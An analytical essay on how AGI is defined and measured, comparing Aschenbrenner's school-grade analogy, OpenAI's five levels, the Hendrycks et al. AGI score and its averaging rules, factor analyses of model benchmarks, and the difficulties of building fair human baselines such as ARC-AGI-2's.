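Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, compared the company's models to schoolchildren in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024).

| Model | Grade | What the model could do | Computing used in training (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Preschooler | Write a few plausible sentences, but barely count to five | 4 × 10^21 |
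| GPT-3 (2020) | Elementary schooler | Tell longer stories, correct grammar, do very basic arithmetic | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Smart high schooler | Write and debug code, solve some competition mathematics, beat most high schoolers on exams | 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 |

He places a model in the school grade at which a child's work of the same quality would have been impressive. He then predicts another jump of the same size by the end of 2027, which could produce models that do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He bases this prediction on the combined effect of growth in computing, better algorithms, and "unhobbling", his word for changes such as tools and longer working time that let a model use abilities it already has.

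School grades mark stages of child development and need not be equal steps on a single scale. GPT-3 used about 75 times as much computing as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used roughly 27 to 133 times as much as GPT-3, so the two steps were similar in size. But if we match the three models to pupils aged 4, 8 and 17, the first step covers four years of childhood and the second covers nine.

Aschenbrenner remarks that AI is developing at about three times the pace of a child, which fits 13 years of growth, from age 4 to 17, in four years. Four more years at that pace would take the 17-year-old to 30. Most people know more at 30 than they did at 17, but the difference is much smaller than between 4 and 17. Taken literally, the analogy therefore implies that progress will slow down, although he uses it to argue the opposite.

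A child's grade also indicates many abilities, because children's abilities tend to develop together. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, pointed out that high schoolers can drive, can do many jobs that GPT-4 couldn't, and don't invent court cases for a legal brief, but few of them can write a shopping list in iambic pentameter. He concluded that putting people and models on the same axis hides these differences. Models have improved a lot since then, so his examples are a poor guide to their abilities in 2026, but his objection doesn't depend on those failures.

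Aschenbrenner's forecast doesn't depend on his comparison of models to school grades, which is the best defence of the comparison. He calls it "highly imperfect", and it conveys well how much models changed in four years. He bases the forecast on growth in computing and algorithms, and defines its endpoint as a system that does an AI researcher's work, which we can check without assigning the system an age. The last grade also has some evidence behind it, since GPT-4 scored better than most high schoolers on the SAT. That result shows that GPT-4 is good at exams, which is a narrower claim than being as capable as a smart high schooler.

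In the same chapter Aschenbrenner also measures models by working time. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens. He estimated that models in 2024 could make good use of only hundreds of tokens, or a few minutes of thought, whereas millions would correspond to months. Unlike the school grades, this scale has equal steps, but it measures how long a model can keep thinking rather than what it achieves, and a model could produce a month's worth of tokens and still get the wrong answer.

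### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI showed its scale to employees at a meeting on 9 July 2024, and it became public when Bloomberg reported it two days later. PYMNTS, citing that report, wrote that OpenAI planned to share the levels with investors and others outside the company. Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with short definitions of the levels, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists those definitions. Some of the best-known details, such as the comparison with a person who has a doctorate, come from press accounts and not from the definitions.

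| Level | Definition in the document, according to Axios | Description in other press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Can interact with people in conversation |
| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting for a user |
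| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can make new inventions |
| 5: Organisations | AI that can do the work of an organisation | Can do the work of an entire organisation |

The third column draws on PYMNTS, Quartz and The Decoder. The differences between the columns matter most at levels 3 and 4. Plenty of software can aid in invention, but making an invention is much harder.

In July 2024 OpenAI executives said the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. More recent models clearly do some of what level 3 describes. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. This is good evidence that Astra can take actions, but it doesn't show that it can work for several days.

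The "several days" requirement is also odd because it refers to how long the AI works, whereas Ngo and METR use the time a person would need. An agent could qualify by taking three days to book a flight, but not by finishing a week of human work in an hour.

Bloomberg described the scale as tracking progress towards human-level AI, but its top level is a system that can do the work of a large organisation, which no human can do alone. If that means one system could replace every engineer, lawyer and accountant at a big company, it would have a wider range of expert skills than anyone alive, and the top level would describe superintelligence.

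This is a fair objection, though it depends on the organisation and on how the system does the work. An organisation can be as small as a village bakery with four employees. And a thousand copies of a system only as good as an average employee might be able to run a company together, without any copy outperforming the best people. Ngo's notation is clearer because it gives the number of people as well as the time. OpenAI's definition would need to include at least the size and type of organisation before anyone could test it.

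A system also doesn't have to reach the levels in order, because they name different kinds of work. AlphaFold helps scientists with research, which fits the document's definition of level 4, but it can't hold a conversation, as level 1 requires. A more general model might find a new mathematical proof in an afternoon and still be unable to manage someone's travel arrangements for three days, which would make it an innovator before it was a reliable agent. The order has some logic, since an agent that reasons badly won't be much use and running a company involves many actions.

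Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on this scale, since none of the five levels has that name. The definition in OpenAI's charter covers most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition without being able to run an organisation, so it might qualify as AGI before level 5. Most paid work doesn't require inventions either, so the system might qualify before level 4.

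## Scoring AI against a well-educated adult, October 2025

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Hendrycks and his colleagues built this definition out of tests, many of which psychologists already give to people, whereas OpenAI published its five levels without a test for any of them. A system gets an AGI score between 0% and 100%, and 100% means it is AGI. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, and his 32 co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew.

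The well-educated adult is an ideal. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything they test, and that a college degree isn't enough to reach it. They report no scores for a sample of people on the whole set of tests, so we don't know what a typical graduate would get, though it would probably be well below 100%.

### Where the list of abilities comes from

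The tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed by studying correlations between scores on mental tests. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, contributes to performance on all of them. Psychologists use factor analysis, which grew out of this idea, to look for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between many tests.

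In an invented example, a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, number series and picture puzzles. Results on the first two tests have a correlation of 0.7, and so do results on the last two. Every other pair has a correlation of 0.4. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, replaces the four results with four new quantities and calculates how much of the variation between people each one captures:

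- All four tests added together: (1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 4 = 62.5%
- The first two tests minus the last two: (1 + 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.4) ÷ 4 = 22.5%
- The difference within each pair of tests: (1 − 0.7) ÷ 4 = 7.5% for each pair

The first quantity corresponds to Spearman's g. The second separates people who know a lot from people who are good at unfamiliar problems, much like Raymond Cattell's distinction between crystallized and fluid intelligence. In 1993 John Carroll surveyed decades of such studies and arranged the results in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of digits, at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now use some version of this theory.

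### GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten categories worth ten points each. They gave reasoning no extra weight. Reasoning tests predict people's results on other mental tests well, but the researchers didn't want to assume that this holds for AI.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
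| Reading and writing | Recognizing letters, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding text, sounds or pictures in mind and changing them | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
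| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things quickly without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Mathematics, reasoning and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Scores for long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed didn't improve. Both models earned three points for speed by reading, writing and doing sums quickly, but they got nothing for the other seven speed tests, which include reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer. GPT-5 was slow with images and sound.

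The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking result. In these tests, the system learns something, such as a phone number, a limerick or a 3,000-word story, and has to recall it in a new session after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, without external tools such as internet search. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the models have to relearn the context of a job each time they start.

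These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish their definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a search found none for newer models. When people were arguing in September 2026 over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI, even Marcus argued from ten other requirements instead of the score, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

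### How GPT-5 earned seven points for reasoning

The reasoning category has five parts.

| Part | Standard | Points available | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 86% on a set of logic questions | 2 | 2 |
| Induction | Percentile on Raven's matrices, which ask for the missing piece of a pattern | 4 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | Human-level accuracy on two tests about what other people know and believe | 2 | 2 |
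| Planning | 90% on two tests, such as fitting a trip around flights and appointments | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptation | Fewer than 15 errors in a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning | 1 | 0 |

The researchers test induction with matrices, which they describe in words for half of the points and show as pictures for the other half. In each half, a system gets no points if it scores below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th and two from the 90th. The median person would therefore get two points out of four, the same as GPT-5.

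The "well-educated adult" is an ordinary graduate in some tests and one of the best graduates in others. An AI gets full marks for listing uses for a pencil in a minute if it matches the typical well-educated adult, but it must solve competition problems to get full marks in algebra.

Some of the tests also measure things that many well-educated adults can't do. Three points depend on producing images and video, such as a short film of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people usually need tools for this, but they count it as a sign of imagination. A blind historian would lose at least 16 points: ten for visual processing, four for visual working memory and two for the picture version of the matrices. This is strange, because the researchers left out touch and movement in order to measure the mind and not its sensors.

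Another problem is that some points depend on pass marks. A model gets four points for not making things up if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on the SimpleQA test. Cutting its rate of false answers from 40% to 6% would earn nothing, but cutting it from 6% to 4% would earn all four points. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 had covered 57% of the distance to AGI, or that the rest would take less time.

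Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples and name existing benchmarks where they can, but they don't provide an automatic test. They let anyone grade a system and expect different graders to arrive at different scores. This approach lets graders switch to better tests as they appear and rephrase questions that a developer may have used in training, but it also makes scores from different graders harder to compare.

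### Adding up a profile that contains a zero

GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities, as percentages from lowest to highest, are 0, 30, 40, 40, 40, 60, 70, 90, 100 and 100. Its overall score depends on the rule used to combine them.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27% | 57% | A gain in any ability makes up for an equal loss in any other |
| Median | 25% | 50% | The best and worst abilities don't matter |
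| Geometric mean (multiply the ten results and take the tenth root) | 0% | 0% | Strengths can offset a weakness, but never a zero |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | Nothing makes up for the weakest ability |

Hendrycks and colleagues average the ability scores, which doesn't fit their own description of intelligence. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. If so, a system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory should score much less than 90%. They concede that such a system would be badly impaired despite its high score, and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

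But strengths partly make up for weaknesses. Models with long context windows can take in a great deal of text at once, so a programmer can give a model all the code for a project instead of expecting it to remember the code from yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and object that this one is expensive and stops working when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. The average is therefore a better guide to how GPT-5 would do on an afternoon's work than on a month's.

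The minimum has the opposite fault, because it gives both models a zero and so hides the large improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A model could satisfy DeepMind's "most tasks" rule despite a zero in one area.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to find a middle way by combining many rules into one score. It uses the generalized mean:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

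Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the results for the ten abilities, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low results count for more. The formula gives the geometric mean at 0 and the harmonic mean at −1, and it approaches the lowest result for very large negative values. Fourati's score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

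The zero is a problem here too, because a computer can't raise zero to a negative power. Fourati replaces it with one millionth and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. (The paper starts from an average of 58%, not the published 57%, but this makes little difference.) The result depends heavily on the replacement value. One billionth would give about 8%, and one hundredth about 39%.

The combined score of 24% is less arbitrary, since it would fall only to about 22% with a true zero. But it jumps when a score of zero rises even slightly. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, its average would have risen by a tenth of a point and its combined score by about 12 points, to 36%. A model that can remember 1% of what a person can is hardly more useful than one that remembers nothing. Fourati also imagines a successor with memory storage at 30%, and the same formula would give it a score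 of about 55%.

Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles on which versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. This is weak support because the puzzles' designers could have changed those scores by making the puzzles easier or harder, without any change in GPT-5.

The choice of averaging rule can also change which of two models ranks higher. Fourati applies the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% to 56.5%), but Claude has the higher harmonic mean (16.8% to 10.8%). A single mathematics contest, on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%, accounts for more than 60% of each model's harmonic calculation, so the harmonic mean mostly compares the models on a test that both almost entirely fail.

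In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) doesn't let strengths make up for weaknesses. A system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of tasks, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and its score for a family is its lowest score on any set of tests in that family. Under this rule, GPT-5's hearing score would fall from 60% to zero, because it earned nothing for rhythm or music. The thresholds can differ between families, so a level can require good reasoning and very little memory. Level 2, the third of five levels because the scale starts at 0, describes broadly capable assistants with only short-term memory. Varying the thresholds seems more sensible than treating all weaknesses alike, but Chojecki gives no numbers for them and grades no models.

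### Does a theory about people describe machines?

Psychologists built the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory by studying differences between people. If everyone gets the same score on a test, the scores can't correlate with anything, so factor analysis can't detect an ability that all people have to the same degree. AI might lack such an ability, and the ten categories wouldn't necessarily show it.

The forum post *a bad definition of agi* makes the related complaint that GPT-5 lacks something hard to name that most people have. It compares the model to a hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked and then tells you that it looks awful. The post doesn't turn this into a test, so it is hard to build a better definition on the complaint. But there is good reason to think that a list based on differences between people has gaps.

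GPT-5's profile also looks nothing like a normal person's. It combines perfect mathematics with an inability to remember a conversation from two days earlier, which would suggest a medical problem in a person. Ten separate categories can describe this profile better than a single IQ score, though someone who had studied machines might choose different categories.

We can look for those categories by applying Spearman's method to models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published results for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Results were available for fewer than half of the model-benchmark pairs. The main analysis uses the 19 models with results on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science).

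The first component, which Krakauer calls G, captured 90% of the variation between these models. In people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically captures 40 to 60%. An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66% across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They preferred the term "achievement" for what they had measured, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

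A high figure means that a model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on the rest. This could be true of 19 very weak models, so a high figure doesn't show that the models are highly intelligent. Hendrycks's score measures how much a model can do, while Krakauer's measures how closely results on different tests correlate across models.

Part of the 90% comes from newer models being better at nearly everything. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the figure fell to 77%, and all the correlations remained positive.

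The "fall" in the title refers to the decline in G's share of the variation as developers began to specialize. G captured 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes this to models becoming more different from one another, for example because some could reason at length before answering. He may be right, but seven models in each period is a very small sample. By 2024 the best models were also nearing full marks on some benchmarks, which leaves less real variation to measure and can weaken correlations by itself.

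For the period after September 2024, Krakauer reports a fall to 64% on four benchmarks and a possible second factor that separates deep reasoning from broad recall. He checked his other analyses by shuffling the results 10,000 times to see what chance alone would produce. The first factor passed this check in every analysis, and a second factor never did. Only four models had the results needed for the later period, which was too few to run the check, and he treats the second factor as a suggestion.

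Krakauer also argues that models trade one ability for another. After he removed G, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the method would produce a negative average even without trade-offs. G is almost exactly the sum of the five results, so once Krakauer removes it, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model above zero on one benchmark must then be below zero on others, and with five benchmarks this gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern of individual correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

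These results can't confirm or refute the ten categories, because the five benchmarks cover only knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. None of them tests hearing or long-term memory storage. Adding a memory test might not have helped. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, and if every model did the same, factor analysis could not detect the models' most serious weakness because there would be no variation in the scores.

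Krakauer also objects to testing models without tools, which he compares to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that people take memory tests without notes, so the same rule is fair for AI. This is a good answer if we want to know what the model itself can remember, but it matters less to a company whose model will always have access to its files.

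### What the score doesn't measure

Hendrycks and colleagues say their score measures neither economic value nor how much work AI can automate. They point out that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A model that scores 100% might still know too little about tax law or plumbing to replace an accountant or a plumber.

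"A Definition of AGI" rejects the idea that an AGI must know everything that all experts know together, since no individual does. This partly avoids a difficulty with DeepMind's Competent AGI, which needs the skills of many professions at once. Full marks still require competition algebra, multivariable calculus, a good ear for music and a visual memory for circuit diagrams, and few well-educated adults have all of these.

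Other limits are easier to fix. The examples are in English, some are specific to the United States, and the knowledge tests cover only some subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. The choice of weights matters for an uneven system. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 51%.

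The score is also a poor indicator of how dangerous a system is. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can design a pandemic virus, attack a power grid or do AI research without people. A system could do any of these things with a score well below 100%, because none of them requires the musical abilities that count toward the score.

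## Choosing and measuring the human comparison group, 2025 to 2026

A percentile compares a system with real people, so the result can depend on which people are tested. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-2 test, listed two human scores when it launched this set of visual puzzles. The average test-taker scored 60%, while the "human panel" scored 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle. A system that solves 80% is therefore better than the average person and worse than the panel.

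### Five human scores on one test

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge. People and machines get two attempts at each.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 people took part in 515 sessions. They worked alone at computers in a conference room, at most 34 at a time, and earned $115 to $150 for 90 minutes plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The dataset's web page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, describes them as members of the general public in San Diego. The results give at least five different measures of how well people do.

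| What the figure counts | Human score |
|---|---|
| Average person, in the launch announcement | 60% |
| All 13,405 attempts at a test grid, including puzzles later dropped | 62% |
| All attempts at a test grid, in the paper's summary of the final test | 66% |
| Attempts grouped by puzzle, in the same summary | 75% |
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

A system that solves 70% beats the average person by the first three figures and loses by the fourth.

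The 100% was a condition of entry. ARC Prize left out any puzzle that fewer than two people had solved, so the panel couldn't have scored less. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a summary of the testing, adds that nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average. With that many testers, the rule lets in some puzzles that hardly anyone can solve. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it is still 26%:

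1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 = 0.26

The 100% also isn't any one person's score. The average participant tried 33 test grids, while each evaluation set has 120 puzzles.

Comparing one run of a model with the pooled results of 400 people clearly favours the people. A fairer comparison would pool several runs of the model too. If a model had a 60% chance of solving each puzzle on any run, and the runs were independent, a single run would score about 60%, but 99.8% of the puzzles would be solved by at least two of ten runs. The true figure would be lower because real runs tend to fail on the same puzzles.

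In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, on its cheaper setting, scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the puzzles. ARC Prize lists a human average of 64.2% and a panel score of 98% for that test, so whether o3 outscored humans depends on which figure is used. The 98% seems to be one person's score, since Chollet and colleagues report that two people had tried the hidden puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. So the "panel" is one or two very able individuals on the first test and several hundred people on the second.

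Better data on ARC-AGI-1 existed for the public puzzles. *H-ARC* (2024) reported results from about 12 people on each training puzzle and about 10 on each evaluation puzzle, scoring only the first test grid where a puzzle had several. Chollet and colleagues decided to run their own tests partly because outside studies had used different participants, time limits and software.

### Whom to sample

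Anyone building a human baseline has to choose the ages, schooling, countries and languages of the people in it, and often does so by default. In 2010 the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan warned that their field relied on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. About 96% of participants in studies published in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialized countries, which had 12% of the world's population. These participants were often unusual compared with the rest of the world, even in how susceptible they were to a simple visual illusion.

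In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) think AI research deserves this criticism even more than psychology does, because AI researchers often recruit whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers.

Schooling obviously affects scores on tests of knowledge. Specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions with four possible answers each. Most adults could only guess, which would give them about 25%. A model that scored 50% would do much better than a random sample of adults but much worse than the specialists.

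The effect is less clear on tests of reasoning. Chollet and colleagues asked participants about their occupation, technical experience, mathematical background and aptitude for puzzles, and found no clear link between these self-reports and their scores. They infer that ARC-AGI-2 measures general problem-solving and not skills from a particular job or education. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that any other group would have done as well. Everyone in the sample had signed up for 90 minutes of computer puzzles in one Californian city, and 30% of those who registered never showed up, so the study couldn't detect the effect of differences between its participants and other people.

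Romero and colleagues propose the largest possible reference group, the population of the world. They put tasks on 18 scales of ability and knowledge, and define a task's level by the share of all people who could do it:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of people who succeed and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is level 2. If 10% of a sample of teenagers solve a problem but only 1% of humanity would, switching to the world population moves the problem up one level. Romero and colleagues estimate the base separately for each ability so that a level means the same thing on every scale. On these scales, current models rank higher for knowledge than for other abilities.

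However, nobody has tested a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues start with results from school tests such as PISA, online reasoning tests and similar studies. They give a language model the question, a description of the people tested and the share who answered correctly, and ask it to estimate the share of the world's population who would. To check the method, they had models extrapolate from subgroups with known results to the full sample, and the best versions made small errors.

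I find this check less reassuring than it sounds, because everyone in both the subgroup and the full sample took the tests. The method also has to work for people who didn't, including adults who left school at ten and haven't sat an exam since, and for them the human baseline is a language model's guess.

### Pay, effort and time

A low score can reflect boredom instead of inability. For *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), researchers recruited 517 English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant explored small simulated worlds and then took a test on them, and 20 people tried each problem. Scores still varied a lot after the researchers removed everyone who failed attention checks. They thought this was often due to differences in effort, so they defined "human" performance as the 80th-percentile score on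 each problem, which was meant to represent "the average engaged human".

The correction can be large. Suppose a test has only right and wrong answers and six of the 20 people solve each problem. The average score is 30%, but the engaged human scores 100% because the 80th-percentile score on every problem is a pass. This composite has the same weakness as the ARC-AGI-2 panel, because no participant needs to have done well on every problem.

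Paying for correct answers is a more direct remedy, but it can have side effects. Participants in ARC-AGI-2 solved an average of 16 test grids per session, or one every 5.6 minutes. Someone who cared only about the $5 rewards would have given up on any puzzle likely to take much longer than that. The same people might have solved well over 60% of a fixed set of puzzles with no time limit. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar payment scheme for the organization's next test. Members of the public in San Francisco got about $130 for 90 minutes plus $5 for each game they beat, with a single attempt at each.

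The time limit alone can change whether a model outperforms people. If half of all engineers finish a programming job within four hours and 90% within eight, a model that succeeds 70% of the time does better than the engineers under a four-hour limit and worse under an eight-hour limit. Both limits are valid, so readers need to know which one was used.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers who include a human baseline to report how long participants had and what resources they could use. Developers get full credit only if they also explain how they motivated the participants. The standard includes these criteria because a poorly run test can underestimate people as well as models. If a developer gives its model many attempts and the best available tools, but gives its human participants an hour and a flat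 fee, the comparison will favor the model.

Sources can disagree even on how long people took. Chollet and colleagues give an average of 2.7 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on its successor, gives about 300 seconds (5 minutes) for the same test.

### Tools and ageing norms

Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the system. Otherwise a test may measure the wrong thing. For example, if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the result shows how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

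Their rule that people should have the same tools as the system becomes awkward when the tool is another AI model, which many systems can now call. The people in the sample should then have a chatbot too, but if most of them copy its answers, the system will tie with most of the sample and its percentile will mean very little. Testers could instead collect one baseline from unaided people, to see whether a machine matches the human mind, and another from people using AI, to show employers whether a human still adds anything.

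Participants may also use AI without permission. If someone at home pastes a question into a chatbot, the "human" score partly reflects the chatbot's answers. ARC Prize avoided most of this risk by testing people in person, which is expensive. It spent about $17 per puzzle, although it thinks people could do the work for $2 to $5.

Baselines also go out of date. In many countries, IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the 20th century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Test publishers therefore have to test new samples periodically and reset the average to 100. At that rate of increase, a performance that scored 100 by the norms of 1950 would score 85 by the norms of 2000, falling from the 50th percentile to the 16th.

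The same thing can happen to a machine. Some of the school results that Romero and colleagues use date from 2003, and the 15-year-olds who took PISA in 2009 are now in their thirties. Norms could also fall. If people stop doing arithmetic because AI does it for them, a model's percentile could rise without the model improving. Anyone reporting a percentile therefore needs to say when the human sample was tested as well as who was in it.

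### Faults in published baselines

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations and concluded that most comparisons between people and models needed more rigour and better documentation. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, summarize the common faults: small samples or convenience samples, different sets of questions for people and models, and no report of the uncertainty in the results. Later research has the same problems, although some researchers acknowledge them openly.

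The human samples can be tiny. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build working AI agents, compares a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 with two people per task. The conditions were otherwise careful, in that people had about four hours, could question the same simulated client as the system, and were graded the same way. On most tasks the system did worse than the better of the two people, and on three it did no better than either. But a system exactly as good as the median person would lose to both of two randomly chosen people a quarter of the time and beat both a quarter of the time, so the result on any single task is very weak evidence. The comparison also uses the average of three successful builds, which favours the system if some of its builds failed.

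*Think Fast* (2026) measured how long people need for tasks that models attempt without writing out their reasoning. The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks and collected 733 attempts, 495 of them correct. They can't give the exact number of participants because their two sets of records used different identifiers. People in AI researchers' networks are probably quicker at such problems than most adults. If they are twice as quick, a model that can do tasks that take them one minute can do tasks that take an ordinary adult two, so a convenience sample can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

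*CogArena* (2026) adapts psychology experiments for AI agents and takes nearly all its human figures from the original studies. Of the 31 baselines for one level of the test, 24 use data that the original researchers released. The participants in those studies did a different version of each task, so a gap between model and human scores could come from the change of version. The developers warn against treating the result as a comparison with people on the same platform, and they plan to collect new human data for all ten tasks.

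Uncertainty is the easiest of these faults to fix. If a system appears to be at the 50th percentile of a random sample of 400 people, the margin of error is about 5 percentile points either way. With 30 people it is about 18 points, so the system could be anywhere from the 32nd to the 68th percentile. These margins account only for chance in who was sampled. They don't account for bias in how people were chosen, which a larger sample wouldn't fix.

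### Is "human" a fixed comparator?

*The Relativity of AGI* makes a more fundamental objection than any of these. People differ in culture, upbringing, education and access to tools, so "human" has no single level of performance attached to it. The paper therefore calls human-level intelligence "a sociological comparison" and rejects it as a definition. In its place, the paper treats AGI as a claim with several blanks to fill in:

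AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ (mu) describes how often each task comes up, Π (pi) is the scoring method, and B is a budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tools. According to the paper, a claim that omits any of these is undefined, and so is neither true nor false.

Even with all the blanks filled in, a system's score depends on the measure used. The paper considers the average score and the highest score the system reaches on all but a small share of tasks. Suppose a system scores 90% on 95 tasks out of 100 and zero on the other five. Its average is 85.5%. By the second measure, it scores 90% if we ignore the worst 5% of tasks, and zero if we ignore only the worst 1%.

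The paper also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can remove a system's AGI status. For example, if AGI requires passing 90% of tasks, a system that passes 92% loses its status when the tasks it fails become three percentage points more common. This is less damaging than it sounds, because that system was already close to the threshold. A system that passes 98% would keep its status unless the tasks it fails became more than eight points more common. Slightly rewording every question is a bigger threat, because the test would look almost the same but a brittle system might fail most of it.

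No computer program can correctly certify every system as AGI or not. This follows from Henry Rice's theorem that no program can decide, for all other programs, whether they have a given kind of behaviour. But testers don't need a method that works for every program, because they can run one system on a finite set of tasks and estimate, with a margin of error, how it would do on similar ones.

The best reply to the point about humans is to specify the sample. The claim that a system "solved more ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than 90% of 407 San Diegans, with two attempts at each" is definite enough to be shown false, unlike the vague "human-level at puzzles". Romero and colleagues make a similar argument by comparing ability scales with the metre. Its inventors defined it as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, which required them to assume a particular shape for the Earth.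 People could still measure cloth with it because they agreed on the unit.

I think this reply succeeds, but it leaves us with a claim about 407 San Diegans, and most people want one about humans in general. The objection applies again whenever someone concludes from such a result that a system is better than "people", and only a better sample can answer it.

### DeepMind's protocol of March 2026

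Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind try to specify the human sample in advance. Their protocol gives people and the system the same unpublished tasks and plots the system's percentile for each of the ten faculties. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, since the way a question is presented can raise or lower the scores of both people and models.

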